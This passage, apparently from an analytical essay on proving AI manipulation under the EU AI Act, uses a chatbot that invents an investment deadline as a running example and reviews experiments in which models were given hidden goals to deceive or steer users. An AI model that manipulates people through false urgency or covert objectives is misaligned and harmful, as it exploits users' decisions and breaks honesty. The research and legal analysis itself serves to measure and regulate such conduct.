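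One could go further and give the chatbot no reward for influencing the customer, but that also removes its incentive to give honest advice. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested this in two simple games. In one, a player can appear strong by defending or weak by retreating, and its opponent decides whether to attack. When they trained the player as if its signal could not affect the opponent, it signalled honestly. In the other game, one player knows a number and a second player bets on it. The informed player usually benefits from a correct bet but sometimes gains more from misleading the bettor. When trained as if it could not influence the bet, it had no reason to report the number and learned nothing useful. Another method, which rejected any policy that a check found deceptive, produced the best honest strategy in both games.

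### Intention, hidden influence and deception

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, without implying that the system has a mind like ours. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the first three dimensions to the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in the Act's ban.

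Covertness means that people do not realise how a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts this at the centre of manipulation, which it defines as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. Ana's deadline does not fit this definition well, because she can read it and may well know that the company wants her to invest. However, she does not know that the deadline is false. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful indicator but warns against relying on it too heavily. Recital 29 of the Act also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

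Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a behavioural test of intent. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. In general, a system intends an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the system once the outcome was guaranteed under that action. To test this, we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does.

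The researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Under the test, GPT-4 intended to get help to the user. In another conversation, the researchers gave it the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting at the word once the user had said it, but continued if he said "apple" instead.

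An engineer could run a similar test on Ana's chatbot by replaying the conversation up to the invented deadline and adding a message in which she says she has already invested. If the chatbot stops inventing deadlines, that suggests it was using them to get her to invest. If it keeps inventing them, it may just be repeating a pattern from its training data. The engineer can replay the chatbot's side of the conversation thousands of times, which isn't possible with Ana's decision.

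The result can mislead, because a new message may change a chatbot's behaviour for some other reason. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive and triggered a refusal. An engineer would therefore need to try several ways of guaranteeing Ana's investment and check that they gave the same result.

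The formal definition also brings back the but-for test. Ward and colleagues prove that if a system intentionally causes an outcome, its choice was a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Their proof relies on a but-for condition. In their example, a recommender is rewarded for viewing time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender still gets its reward, but it didn't intentionally cause the viewing, because the app would have kept running whatever it recommended.

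If her friend's recommendation was enough, Ana is in much the same position as the sleeping user. If the chatbot's model of the world allows for customers who would invest without a deadline, we can say that it uses deadlines intending to make customers invest, but not that it intentionally caused Ana to invest. The definition also needs a set of alternative policies, so we have to choose a baseline again.

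Defining deception raises the same difficulty. According to Sahbane and colleagues' summary, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and others, defines a system as deceiving someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the system does not believe it. All these terms refer to behaviour. Someone believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was false.

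This lets us test whether the chatbot believes in the deadline. We can change the closing date in the information it receives, and if it still mentions midnight, it does not believe in the deadline. But if Ana would have invested even after learning that the fund stays open, a test that looks only at whether she invests implies that she did not believe in the deadline either. That is hard to accept if she read it and worried about it all evening. We could also count other behaviour, such as whether she would have read the risk document if she had known there was no hurry. If she would have, then she believed the deadline and acted on it, even though she would have invested anyway.

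Evidence of a chatbot's intentions may be most useful for proving that a technique had "the objective" of distorting behaviour. The European Commission accepts that the system itself can pursue such an objective, even if nobody programmed it to. An authority would have to show more than an intention to sell the fund, because the objective must involve impairing people's ability to decide. Ward and colleagues' definition helps because it also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. If replays show that the chatbot rushes hesitant customers but stops when rushing them would no longer produce a sale, that is evidence that it rushes them in order to sell. If the Court of Justice accepted that "thereby causing" can describe an objective, the authority could combine this evidence with proof of likely harm and would not need to show that any customer's decision had changed.

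## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

To show that a chatbot changed people's decisions, an authority will probably need experiments. Researchers have run several large ones, which leave little doubt that talking to an AI system can change what people think and do. But most compare a chat meant to persuade with a chat about something else. In Ana's case, the right comparison is with the same chatbot without the false deadline, and few experiments have tested anything close to that.

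### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

The best match for Ana's case is the study that Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) from efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it). Propensity is evidence about the technique in point (a), and efficacy is evidence about the decision. Neither shows that the technique changed the decision, because the same conversation may also contain good arguments. The researchers therefore call the efficacy they measured "persuasive" rather than manipulative.

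The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each had a task about public policy, finance or health, and began by rating their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then decided which of three groups they joined:

- In the manipulation group, participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
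- In the hidden-goal group, Gemini had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- The control group did not talk to Gemini. They turned over cards that were themselves slanted. If the aim was to promote the risky fund, for example, they saw three arguments for it and three against the safer one.

The finance task resembles Ana's choice. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar round sum in pounds or rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one, and did so again after the conversation or the cards. They could then keep a small bonus, $1 in the US, or stake it on their chosen split, believing that the stake could double or halve. In the policy task they could sign a petition and donate money, and in the health task they could ask to see an adviser and pay for a trial of a food supplement. The funds,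 charities and supplements were fictitious.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search Gemini's responses for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. That model detected at least one cue in 30.3% of responses in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the hidden-goal group. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups of people, so the study provides little evidence about false deadlines.

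The next table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Firmer view" covers people who started neutral or on the side that Gemini or the cards promoted, and "switched sides" covers those who started on the other side.

| Task and outcome | Manipulation | Hidden goal | Slanted cards | Significant difference between the two Gemini groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
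| Policy: firmer view | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Finance: firmer view | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
| Health: firmer view | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
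| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

The rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate people, but the instruction significantly changed only three of the 12 outcomes and none of the actions.

On health, unlike the other topics, the hidden-goal chatbot gave fewer people a firmer view than the cards did, and this difference was also significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made the chatbot duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, giving 58% of eligible readers a firmer view, compared with 17% for the finance cards. A chatbot can look harmless because the alternative is very persuasive, as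 Ana's did next to the salesman.

The researchers also found large differences in outcomes between countries, especially between India and the other two. Those comparisons combined all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they don't show that AI manipulation works better in one country than in another.

### Why more manipulation rarely made a difference

Comparing the two Gemini groups is close to comparing a chatbot with the same chatbot minus its manipulative techniques, but the hidden-goal version still used some cues. If cues were spread randomly across responses, 37% of five-response conversations in the hidden-goal group would contain at least one, compared with 84% in the manipulation group. The real shares may be lower because cues probably cluster in certain conversations. The instruction to manipulate may also have changed Gemini's other arguments.

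The similar outcomes have at least three possible explanations. One is that the cues had no effect because participants listened to Gemini's arguments and ignored the appeals to fear and guilt. In that case, the cues fail both the but-for test and the NESS test.

Perhaps the cues did influence people, but ordinary argument would have been enough to persuade them without the cues. The hidden-goal version still had the goal of persuading people, so it presumably used something else in place of the cues. The same is true of Ana if her friend's recommendation would have persuaded her anyway. The cues again fail the but-for test, but they can pass the NESS test.

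Or perhaps the cues changed some decisions but the study could not detect the effect. In the finance task, 62.3% of the manipulation group staked their bonus, compared with 59.9% of the hidden-goal group. With about 1,145 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. If the true effect were 3 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. Appeals to fear may also have persuaded some people and put off just as many, which would leave the average unchanged.

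A company accused of manipulation would prefer either of the first two readings, but it could not base its defence on this result alone, because a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

The exceptions in finance and health do not settle the matter either. Some outcomes differed there, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their automated judge. The cue rates in those conversations differed, but the outcomes barely did. The judge was also much less reliable on hard examples, with an accuracy of 95% on a set with clear positive and negative cases and 57% on a set full of borderline ones.

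Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations with a particular cue were more likely to change people's minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. Maligning other groups was associated with more, as was casting doubt on what people hear from the news or from those around them. These associations don't establish that fear backfires or that maligning works.

These correlations can't show that, because the cues were not randomly assigned to conversations. Gemini's replies depended on what each participant had written. Suppose 50 people are receptive and 50 are resistant, and Gemini appeals to fear with 10 of the receptive people and 40 of the resistant ones. Without the appeal, 70% of receptive people and 20% of resistant people would change their minds, and the appeal adds 10 percentage points in both groups. Of the 50 people who receive the appeal, 8 receptive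 and 12 resistant people change their minds, or 40%. Of the 50 who don't, 28 receptive and 2 resistant people do, or 60%. The appeal would seem to make people less likely to change their minds, even though it made both groups more likely to.

A positive correlation can mislead in the same way if Gemini maligns other groups mostly when a participant already seems to dislike them. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

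If removing a cue makes no difference, the cue may have done nothing, or the ordinary arguments may have been enough without it. Researchers could not tell these cases apart even with a perfect estimate of the cue's effect. They would have to remove the ordinary arguments as well and test whether the cue then mattered.

### What the bonus result implies about individuals

Staking the bonus was a yes-or-no choice, so we can compute persuasion rates from it. In the manipulation group, 713 of 1,144 people (62.3%) staked it, compared with 531 of 1,020 card readers (52.1%), a difference of 10.3 percentage points.

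If the conversation dissuaded nobody from staking the bonus, the forward persuasion rate is 10.3/47.9, or 21%. About one in five people who would have kept the bonus after reading the cards staked it because they talked to Gemini instead. The backward rate is 10.3/62.3, or 16%, so about five in six of those who staked the bonus after talking to Gemini would also have done so after reading the cards. Without the no-backlash assumption, the backward rate could be anywhere from 16% to 77%.

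Those figures compare a manipulative chatbot with the cards. If we use the hidden-goal chatbot as the baseline instead, the range for the backward rate becomes 4% to 64%, and because of sampling error the 4% could be zero. The second range is closer to the question in point (a), but it would be of little help to an authority.

The bonus is also an imperfect measure of whether people followed Gemini's advice. Participants staked it on their own final split between the funds, so someone who rejected the advice but was confident in her own judgement would also count as following it. Part of the effect may come from people feeling surer of themselves after a discussion.

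### Baselines in the political experiments

Most of the other large experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, how it had been trained, and which of eight persuasive strategies it used. They measured most effects against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

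Against that baseline, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and models that focused on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Focusing on facts therefore added only 2.3 points over the simpler instruction. The researchers also used a third baseline, in which people read a 200-word persuasive message. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than the message did.

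To test deception, the researchers compared a model told to use fabricated information with the same model told, as usual, to use facts. The fabricating version was no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the test was weak. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". He and his colleagues found that persuasive conversations tended to contain many claims, and that models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The false claims therefore look like a by-product of the persuasion, but this can't be assumed of a lie like Ana's deadline, which works by hurrying people.

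Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which voters talked with an AI model randomly assigned to support one of the top two candidates. Comparing the two groups shows how voters' preferences would have differed if they had talked to an advocate for the other candidate. That difference can be larger than the effect of talking to either advocate compared with having no conversation, because the two advocates push preferences in opposite directions.

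Other experiments have compared AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models against members of the public, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The baseline was a non-political chat with GPT-4o. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much AI can write in the time available.

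In the last of these experiments, which involved real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21p more on average than those who had a neutral chat, and about 15p more than those who talked to a fundraiser. A charity could therefore expect to gain about 15p per person if it replaced its fundraisers with AI, or about 21p if it had never had fundraisers.

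Hackenburg and colleagues also report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. This figure compares people's answers before and after the conversation, so it isn't a forward persuasion rate, though it resembles one. Some of these people might also have changed their answer after a neutral chat.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

In all these experiments, the researchers ensured that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and gave 3,160 American voters about a month to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight weeks.

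One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

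The hidden instruction moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (95% interval 17 to 25). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden instruction's effect was barely distinguishable from zero and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The baseline for the covert effect was the same assistant without the extra instruction, which is almost exactly the comparison Ana's case needs. The baseline for the open conversation was a chat about autumn. The 21 points therefore measure the effect of a whole conversation about basic income, while the 1 point measures the effect of one change to an otherwise useful product.

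Much of the gap arose because the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features midway to encourage economic topics. To estimate the effect on people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side, they divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had such a conversation. The resulting estimate was twice the average effect, but still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected nobody else. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

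An authority can use the average effect over all users to measure what the company's instruction did to its customers as a whole. The effect on those who received an argument is more relevant to someone like Ana, who did read the deadline. Even an average effect of 1 percentage point would mean at least 10,000 changed answers among a million users.

Users in the covert group did not say they had lost trust in the assistant, and they used it about as much as the others did. But they were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. The study is a better test of a hidden purpose than of manipulative techniques, because the assistant could follow its instructions by giving ordinary arguments.

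### Attitudes and actions

Point (a) is about decisions, so evidence about opinions is useful only if opinions predict what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The control group talked to AI about a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

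The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and with so few strategies a moderate correlation would be easy to miss. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures.

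All eight strategies increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The most effective combined all the others, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing. Using facts alone instead would have kept about two-thirds of the effect. We would expect this if ordinary argument is often enough to persuade people to sign, although facts and emotional appeals may persuade different sorts of people.

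The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. Ana is like the second group if her friend has already made the fund sound attractive. A false deadline might get her to transfer her savings that evening without changing her opinion of the fund. A trial that measured only customers' opinions of the fund could miss the deadline's whole effect.

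In Google DeepMind's finance task, the share of people who hypothetically switched funds was 30 percentage points higher with Gemini under manipulative instructions than with the cards. The share who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher. An authority that used the first figure to estimate the effect on real investment decisions would probably overstate it.

### How long the effects last

The persuasive effect of AI fades at different rates in different studies. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. They later compared AI with human experts and contacted participants again after a median of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they offered participants another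 £1 to keep or donate. Those who had talked to AI no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a fundraiser.

Velez and colleagues saw a similar decline in a pilot study. For just over a week, they had their assistant follow an instruction to give some users a one-sided case for social media whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. The effect was close to zero by the end of the main study, about nine weeks after they removed the instruction.

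A company could cite such results to argue that its chatbot does no lasting damage. That argument would be reasonable for opinions but weak for a decision that is hard to reverse. The deadline only has to influence Ana until she makes the transfer. If her enthusiasm has gone by the following month, she still owns the fund and may already have lost money.

How long an effect lasts matters more when the harm depends on repeated decisions. If Ana had signed up to invest €200 a month and could stop at any time, a fading effect would limit her losses, unless the chatbot kept renewing its influence. The follow-ups mostly tested what was left after one conversation, so they don't show whether the effects would accumulate over a year of conversations.

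### Experiments cannot cause serious harm

The ban concerns significant harm, but Akbulut and colleagues write that it would be indefensible to inflict real harm on participants, so they used small sums and explained the deception afterwards. In the American and British finance tasks, participants could lose at most half of a $1 or £1 bonus. Signing a petition and giving away £1 are also low-stakes decisions.

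We don't know how well these results apply to decisions about someone's savings. A false deadline may be less effective when people have €20,000 at stake, because they check claims more carefully, or more effective, because they fear missing a large gain. We can't find out which from an experiment with a $1 bonus.

Theוsettings also differ from ordinary life in what participants could check and what they knew. In Google DeepMind's policy task, participants could not leave the browser window, because the researchers did not want them to discover that the charities were invented. Ana could have opened another tab and looked up the fund's closing date. If manipulation works mainly on people who don't check, a study that prevents checking may overstate its effect. A study may understate the effect if participants know about the persuasion. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election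 experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Velez and colleagues warned theirs that they might see persuasive material.

Researchers can study propensity without putting anyone at risk by having one language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their main study, giving Gemini more aggressive instructions than they could use with people. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when they told it to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates are more than double those in the real conversations, so simulated users are a poor guide to how often a model manipulates real ones. Simulations also can't measure efficacy, because a simulated investor has no savings to lose and no decision to change.

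The ethical objection is weaker when a company already uses a technique on its customers. Researchers could then remove the technique for a randomly chosen group, which would reduce that group's risk without adding to anyone else's.

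## Experiments when several techniques would each have worked

The obvious experiment on Ana's chatbot is to remove the false deadline for some customers and count how many fewer invest. An experiment that removes one component is called an ablation, and it misses the same causes as the but-for test. If accurate facts would have persuaded most customers anyway, removing the deadline changes very little, even if the deadline alone would have persuaded many of them.

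### A two-by-two trial

Suppose the company randomly assigns customers to four versions of the chatbot. One gives them accurate facts about the fund, one invents a deadline to create urgency, one does both, and one does neither. The table shows the share of customers in each group who invest.

| | No false urgency | False urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 20% | 55% |
| Facts | 60% | 62% |

Removing urgency from the full conversation lowers investment by 2 percentage points, while adding urgency to the conversation with neither technique raises it by 35 points. Both figures are correct, but the company would cite the first and its critics the second.

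Out of every 100 customers, 20 invest with neither technique. Facts alone persuade 40 more than that, urgency alone persuades 35 more, and both together persuade 42 more. Under the no-backlash assumption, anyone who would invest after one technique would also invest after both, so the 40 and the 35 must all be among the 42. At least 40 + 35 − 42 = 33 people must therefore belong to both groups, meaning either technique alone would have persuaded them. The number can't be higher than 35, because urgency alone persuades only 35.

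| Type of customer | If nobody needs both techniques | If as many as possible need both |
|---|---|---|
| Already convinced | 20 | 20 |
| Moved by either technique alone | 33 | 35 |
| Moved by facts but not by urgency | 7 | 5 |
| Moved by urgency but not by facts | 2 | 0 |
| Moved only by both together | 0 | 2 |
| Immovable | 38 | 38 |

The general formula, with *p* for the share who invest, is

*p*(both) − *p*(facts) − *p*(urgency) + *p*(neither) = share who need both − share whom either would move.

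Here the result is −33. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, a paper on medical statistics, uses the same sum to look for the opposite pattern. Under a comparable assumption, a result above zero proves that some people need both treatments.

The minimum of 33 depends on the no-backlash assumption. Without it, the same results could also mean that facts persuade 40 people, urgency persuades a different 35, and the combination puts off 33 customers who would have invested after one technique alone, perhaps because the deadline makes the facts look like part of a sales pitch. Each customer in 100 whom the combination puts off lowers the minimum by at most one. If it puts off five, at least 28 customers would still have invested after either technique alone.

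An overlap of 33 is also larger than we would expect by chance. If customers' responses to facts and to urgency were unrelated, only about 18 of the 80 who were not already convinced would respond to both. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows how such overlaps arise in disease. In one example, the exposure makes a person ill if she also has condition 1, and conditions 2 and 3 together make her ill even without the exposure. If each condition affects 40% of people independently, 6.4% of exposed people have two sufficient causes. If the second cause instead requires condition 1 and one other condition, the figure rises to 16%, because the two causes now share a condition. Persuasion techniques probably share conditions too, since both facts and urgency work better on someone who has savings and already finds the fund tempting.

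The trial does not show which technique led customers to invest if either one alone would have persuaded them. When these customers heard both, the facts may have persuaded all of them before the deadline appeared, the deadline may have rushed them into investing before they had taken in the facts, or both may have been on their minds when they paid. Each possibility, and any mixture of them, produces the same four percentages, so a larger trial would not help.

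Gatto and Campbell warn that this sort of redundancy can hide a real cause. If facts alone had persuaded as many customers as both techniques together, removing urgency would not have reduced the number who paid, even if urgency had rushed 30 of them into paying.

### Choosing a design

The two-by-two trial combines several designs that researchers often use separately. The table applies each design to urgency and shows how many chatbot versions (arms) it requires.

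| Design | Effect of urgency, in percentage points | Arms for 2 techniques | Arms for 8 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: take each technique out of the full conversation | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Addition: put each technique into an empty conversation | 35 | 3 | 9 |
| Removal and addition | 2 and 35 | 4 | 18 |
| Full factorial: test every combination | 2 and 35 | 4 | 256 |
| Shapley-style average over all orders | 18.5 | 4 | 256 |

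A removal trial starts from the conversation that customers actually have, so it is closest to the comparison in point (a). But when techniques overlap, the difference to detect is small. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 62% to 60%, the company would need about 9,300 people in each arm, compared with about 30 per arm for the rise from 20% to 55%.

Addition shows what a technique can do on its own. But it starts from an artificial conversation, and it misses techniques that work only in combination. For example, a deadline may have no effect on someone who has heard nothing good about the fund.

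Psychologists have had similar trouble finding out which parts of a therapy work. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. One group received the full therapy, which encouraged patients to be more active, challenged their negative thoughts and worked on their deeper beliefs. A second group received only the first two parts, and a third received only the encouragement to be active. The three groups, each of 50 patients, did not differ significantly. The trial tested only three of the eight possible combinations, and all three included encouragement to be active. It therefore could not show what that encouragement achieved, or what the other parts would have achieved without it, although some observers concluded that encouraging activity is sufficient.

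A full factorial trial tests every combination of the techniques. It uses participants efficiently because each person contributes to the estimate for every technique, but the number of arms doubles with each added technique, from 16 arms for four techniques to 128 for seven.

Researchers can reduce the number of arms by running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart. Watkins and Newbold's own trial, IMPROVE-2, tested seven components of online therapy on 767 adults with depression in 32 arms instead of 128. According to *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a paper on biomaterials, such fractions are appropriate only if interactions between the factors are negligible compared with their separate effects. That is a bad assumption for a trial looking for redundant techniques, because redundancy is itself an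 interaction. In the two-by-two trial, for example, urgency adds 35 points without facts but only 2 with them.

The last row of the table uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It averages what each technique adds across every possible order of introducing them. Urgency adds 35 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the facts, for an average of 18.5. The facts add 40 points if they come first and 7 if they come after urgency, for an average of 23.5. The two averages add up to the full 42-point effect, whereas the removal effects add up to only 9 and the addition effects to 75.

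This average is useful for dividing credit or blame, but it is easily misread as meaning that 18.5 in 100 customers invested because of urgency. It also includes an order in which the chatbot withholds accurate facts, although the law does not require the chatbot to withhold them. Eight techniques have 40,320 possible orders, but the 256 arms provide all the figures needed, and researchers can estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

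An authority may need only two arms, one with the chatbot as it is and one with a version that uses no manipulative technique. If the percentages above came from false urgency and a false guarantee, instead of urgency and facts, this comparison would show the full 42 points, and the authority would need more arms only to divide the effect between the two lies. When the redundant influence is lawful, as the facts are, the comparison still shows only 2 points.

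The same flaw affects research on how AI models work internally. Researchers often switch off one component of a neural network and check whether the output changes. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that this misses redundant components, and that some networks contain backups that take over when the main component is switched off. Testing every combination is impractical in a large network, so he recommends switching on inactive components as well as switching off active ones.

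Leave-one-out measures of what influenced a model's answer have the same limitation. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models correctly report which information their answers depended on. They counted a piece of information as influential if the model gave the answer it supported, but gave that answer at most once in four further attempts without it. Suppose a user suggests an answer and a retrieved document supports it, and either alone would have led the model to give that answer. Removing one leaves the other, so neither counts as influential, and a model that says it relied on nothing gets a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues say that they measure dependence, not what the model used internally. This problem did not arise when they gave models several pieces of information at once, because the pieces supported conflicting answers.

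### Trials that varied the tactics

Removing a component sometimes does make a large difference. In *Just the facts* (2025), Thomas Costello and colleagues investigated why conversations with GPT-4 reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. They randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted through most of the changes, such as telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds, asking them to debate it, making its answers concise, or having it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

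Facts therefore worked alone, but other persuasion did not work without them. This is nearly the opposite of the two-by-two example, where urgency could replace facts for most of the people it moved. The difference may arise because the AI was trying to change a belief in this study and an action in the example. Costello and colleagues think the conversations work by answering people's specific reasons for believing a theory. A false deadline doesn't address those reasons, but it can still get someone to make a transfer, so their result doesn't show that manipulative techniques are harmless when the outcome is an action.

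The strategies' effects overlapped more in the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The best single strategy, which helped people plan when and how they would act, raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, only 2.5 points less than all the strategies combined. Each of the seven single strategies raised signing by at least 16.2 points. If their effects added up, the total would be more than 113 points, but the signing rate can't rise by more than 100.

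The strategies may have been redundant, so that people persuaded by one would also have signed after another. But all eight arms shared an instruction to persuade the user to sign without revealing that aim. This instruction may have produced most of the effect, and no arm tested it without a strategy. The therapy trial had the same gap. Hackenburg and colleagues had avoided it in their 2025 experiments on opinions by including a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

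A smaller trial tested manipulation directly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with the help of one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version tried to help the user. Another had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included a product that did not exist and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

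| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful option: financial | Switched to a harmful option: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(These figures are from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. Google DeepMind's two Gemini groups also differed little on most outcomes. But in Sabour's trial, even the model without the list was told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and then select a strategy. The trial therefore tested what the list added to a model that was already choosing strategies. It also had no neutral model with the list, which would have been the fourth combination of objective and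 list.

The trial was also small. In the financial scenarios, each version had just under 40 people, who each made three decisions. Even if we treat those decisions as independent, the results are compatible with the list lowering the rate of harmful choices by 14 percentage points or raising it by 11.

Participants' ratings of the options are weak evidence of redundancy. In the financial scenarios, the list made the hidden objective more attractive and the best option less attractive, without increasing the number of people who switched. We would expect this if the tactics mostly reinforced choices people had already made. But the ratings showed the opposite pattern in the emotional scenarios, so the financial result may be due to chance.

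The trial also gives a reason to doubt the no-backlash assumption. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who interacted with the version that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the hidden objective and none for the neutral version. The tactics may have persuaded some people while alerting others.

### When the chatbot substitutes another tactic

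Researchers can delete a sentence from a leaflet and leave the rest unchanged, but they usually have to tell a chatbot not to use a technique. If the chatbot still has the goal of making a sale, it may use a different one instead.

Suppose that in the two-by-two trial, the chatbot in the facts-only arm made up for the missing deadline by making customers feel guilty. That arm's 60% then measures facts plus guilt. If facts alone would have persuaded only 50%, removing urgency without a substitute would have lowered the persuasion rate by 12 points instead of 2, and the minimum number of people moved by either technique would fall from 33 to 23. Substitution therefore makes the removed technique look less important and the facts look more capable of replacing it.

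Sabour and colleagues' results show that a model readily adjusts its tactics. With the same list of tactics available, GPT-4o used urgency in 3.0% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones. It used guilt in 2.4% of financial replies and 5.1% of emotional ones.

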